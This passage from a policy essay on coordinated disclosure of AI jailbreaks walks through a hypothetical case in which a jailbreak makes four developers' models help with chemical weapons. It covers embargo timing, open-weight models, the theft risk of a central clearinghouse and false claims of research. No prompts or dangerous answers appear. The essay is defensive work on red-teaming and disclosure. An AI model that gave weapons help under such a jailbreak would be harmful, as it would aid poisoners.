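| March 11 | Birch disputes the grade, and an outside chemist upholds it | The outside chemist sees the answers but not the method |
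| March 25 | Alder, Birch and Cedar finish their repairs, and the researcher tests them | The researcher learns whether variations of the method still work |
| May 3 | The 60-day embargo ends, and the clearinghouse publishes a notice | The public sees which models the flaw affected, its grade, and when each developer learned of it and repaired it |
| November | The researcher publishes a technical paper | Readers see the type of weakness and which defences worked, but no prompts or answers |

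The researcher tests only one model before reporting, and the clearinghouse checks the others. This limits how much dangerous material the researcher receives and how many developers might mistake the tests for an attack. The researcher deletes the answers once the chemists have a copy.

The developers all learn of the flaw at the same time so that none of them gains from keeping quiet. If Alder heard first, it could repair its own model and leave its competitors exposed. Each developer also searches its records for earlier uses of the method. If Cedar finds that someone used it to ask about nerve agents, Cedar reports the user's account to the police, and the clearinghouse warns other developers before May 3.

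The public notice might read: "A jailbreak caused models from four developers to help with chemical weapons. All four developers received notice on March 4. Alder, Birch and Cedar fixed the flaw by March 25. Dogwood has not fixed it." An attacker would learn that Dogwood's model has a weakness but not how to exploit it. Dogwood's customers and regulators would have reason to ask why it hasn't fixed a flaw that three competitors fixed within three weeks.

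The four developers share the cost of the bounty. They pay it when the chemists confirm the grade, rather than when the repairs are finished, so that Dogwood's delay doesn't cost the researcher money.

### If one model has openly released weights

Now suppose Dogwood had released its model's weights in January, and people have downloaded thousands of copies. Dogwood can publish a repaired version, but it cannot recall the copies or make anyone replace them. An embargo gives developers time to finish a repair, but that repair would not fix the copies people already have.

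Alder, Birch and Cedar have repaired their own models, but the method still works on Dogwood's old copies, so it has to stay secret much longer. The November paper could describe the defences but probably not the weakness. Transluce makes a similar exception and may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when the model has open weights or nobody can feasibly repair it.

The list of recipients also changes. Companies that host Dogwood's model for others can add a filter or switch to the repaired version, so they should hear on March 4, when the developers do. CNAS recommends strengthening the likely targets when a jailbreak releases dangerous abilities. Here that would mean asking chemical suppliers to watch for certain orders and telling poison specialists what to expect. Neither group needs to see the jailbreak.

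Grading the flaw becomes harder. Anthropic's scale lets graders raise the level when no fix is near, which seems to apply here. But people who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards altogether, so one more jailbreak may give them little. The more important finding is that Dogwood's model can give accurate help with a chemical weapon at all. This is a dangerous capability and not just a flaw, so the finding should also go to the kind of central coordinator that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has proposed. IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also asks developers to accept such findings from independent researchers.

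The clearinghouse should still publish a notice on May 3 and name Dogwood, because readers already assume that someone can defeat an open model's safeguards. It should leave out the chemists' view of how accurate the answers were, because a poisoner could use it to judge whether the model was worth downloading.

Reporting the flaw achieves less here than it would if Dogwood controlled the model. It still leads to repairs at three other developers, and it gives Dogwood evidence it should consider before releasing the weights of its next model, because nobody can recall those weights once they are public.

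### Theft, overload and permanent secrecy

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks that criminals and intelligence services would want, a danger Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. CERT/CC's coordination platform once had a flaw that exposed users' information to other account holders, according to AKAOMA's *cert CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*. FLARE-AI avoids a central store by leaving the report with the researcher. But every recipient then has a copy, and a thief could steal it from whichever recipient has the weakest security.

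Deleting the methods in old reports reduces the danger more than secrecy alone. Suppose the clearinghouse receives one serious report every five days and deletes each method after 60 days. It would hold about 12 methods at a time, compared with 365 after five years if it kept everything. Some of the old methods might still work on poorly repaired models, and those affecting open models would work indefinitely. The clearinghouse could keep the grade, the dates and a hash of each report, which would be enough to prove later who reported what.

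Dangerous answers need stricter treatment than the methods used to obtain them, because a developer can block a method but cannot withdraw a published description of a dangerous virus. When an embargo ends, the history of the flaw should therefore be published, but never the answers. Developers could also provide test accounts on which their filters treat a harmless subject, such as baking yeast, as forbidden. A researcher who obtained forbidden facts about yeast would have shown that the filter fails without learning anything dangerous. Chemists and biologists would still need to test whether the model's answers on dangerous subjects were accurate, but far fewer people would see those answers.

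Too many reports could also overwhelm the staff. At a forum in July 2026, participants in the CVE Program, who help maintain the public catalogue of software flaws, said AI had increased the work of checking and repairing flaws (CVE Program, 2026). A clearinghouse that accepted every jailbreak would soon have the same problem. It could accept only universal jailbreaks and those that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and require a working demonstration. CERT/CC likewise declines some cases and advises the researchers to contact the company directly.

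An embargo can become permanent if a developer can extend it by saying that the repair needs more time. VulnCheck grants no extensions, which is too strict for a jailbreak that could help someone make a poison. A better rule would let an independent reviewer keep the method secret for a further fixed period, with written reasons, but would not let anyone delay the notice that the flaw exists. CERT/CC's jailbreak notice of April 2025 shows that this can work, since CERT/CC published it even though six companies had not provided a statement.

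### False claims of good faith

A poisoner could claim to be a researcher before asking a model for help or after a developer closes the account. The first claim is easier to check because registered testers would use special accounts and approved questions. A developer that noticed a suspicious request could ask the clearinghouse whether the account and the question belonged to a test. If either did not, employees would review the request like any other.

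Claims of research made after a ban are harder to judge, because HackerOne's model protects good-faith research from the start and many honest people test a model before they think to register. A reviewer could look for evidence that is hard to invent afterwards, such as notes from before the ban, a draft report, or requests that stopped once the flaw was clear. Asking for a recipe, then for suppliers, then for ways to avoid the police goes beyond testing a filter. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer should ask specialists to check the case discreetly and keep the account closed until they finish.

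Registration would not stop a capable impostor. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases had genuine institutional posts, and someone like them could probably pass an identity check. The approved questions would limit what such a person could learn from testing, but the tester might still discover a working method and use it privately under another name. Bounty programmes already run this risk. Fast repairs reduce it for models that developers control, and records of earlier tests would give investigators a short list of people who knew the method. Neither would help much with an open model running on a private computer.
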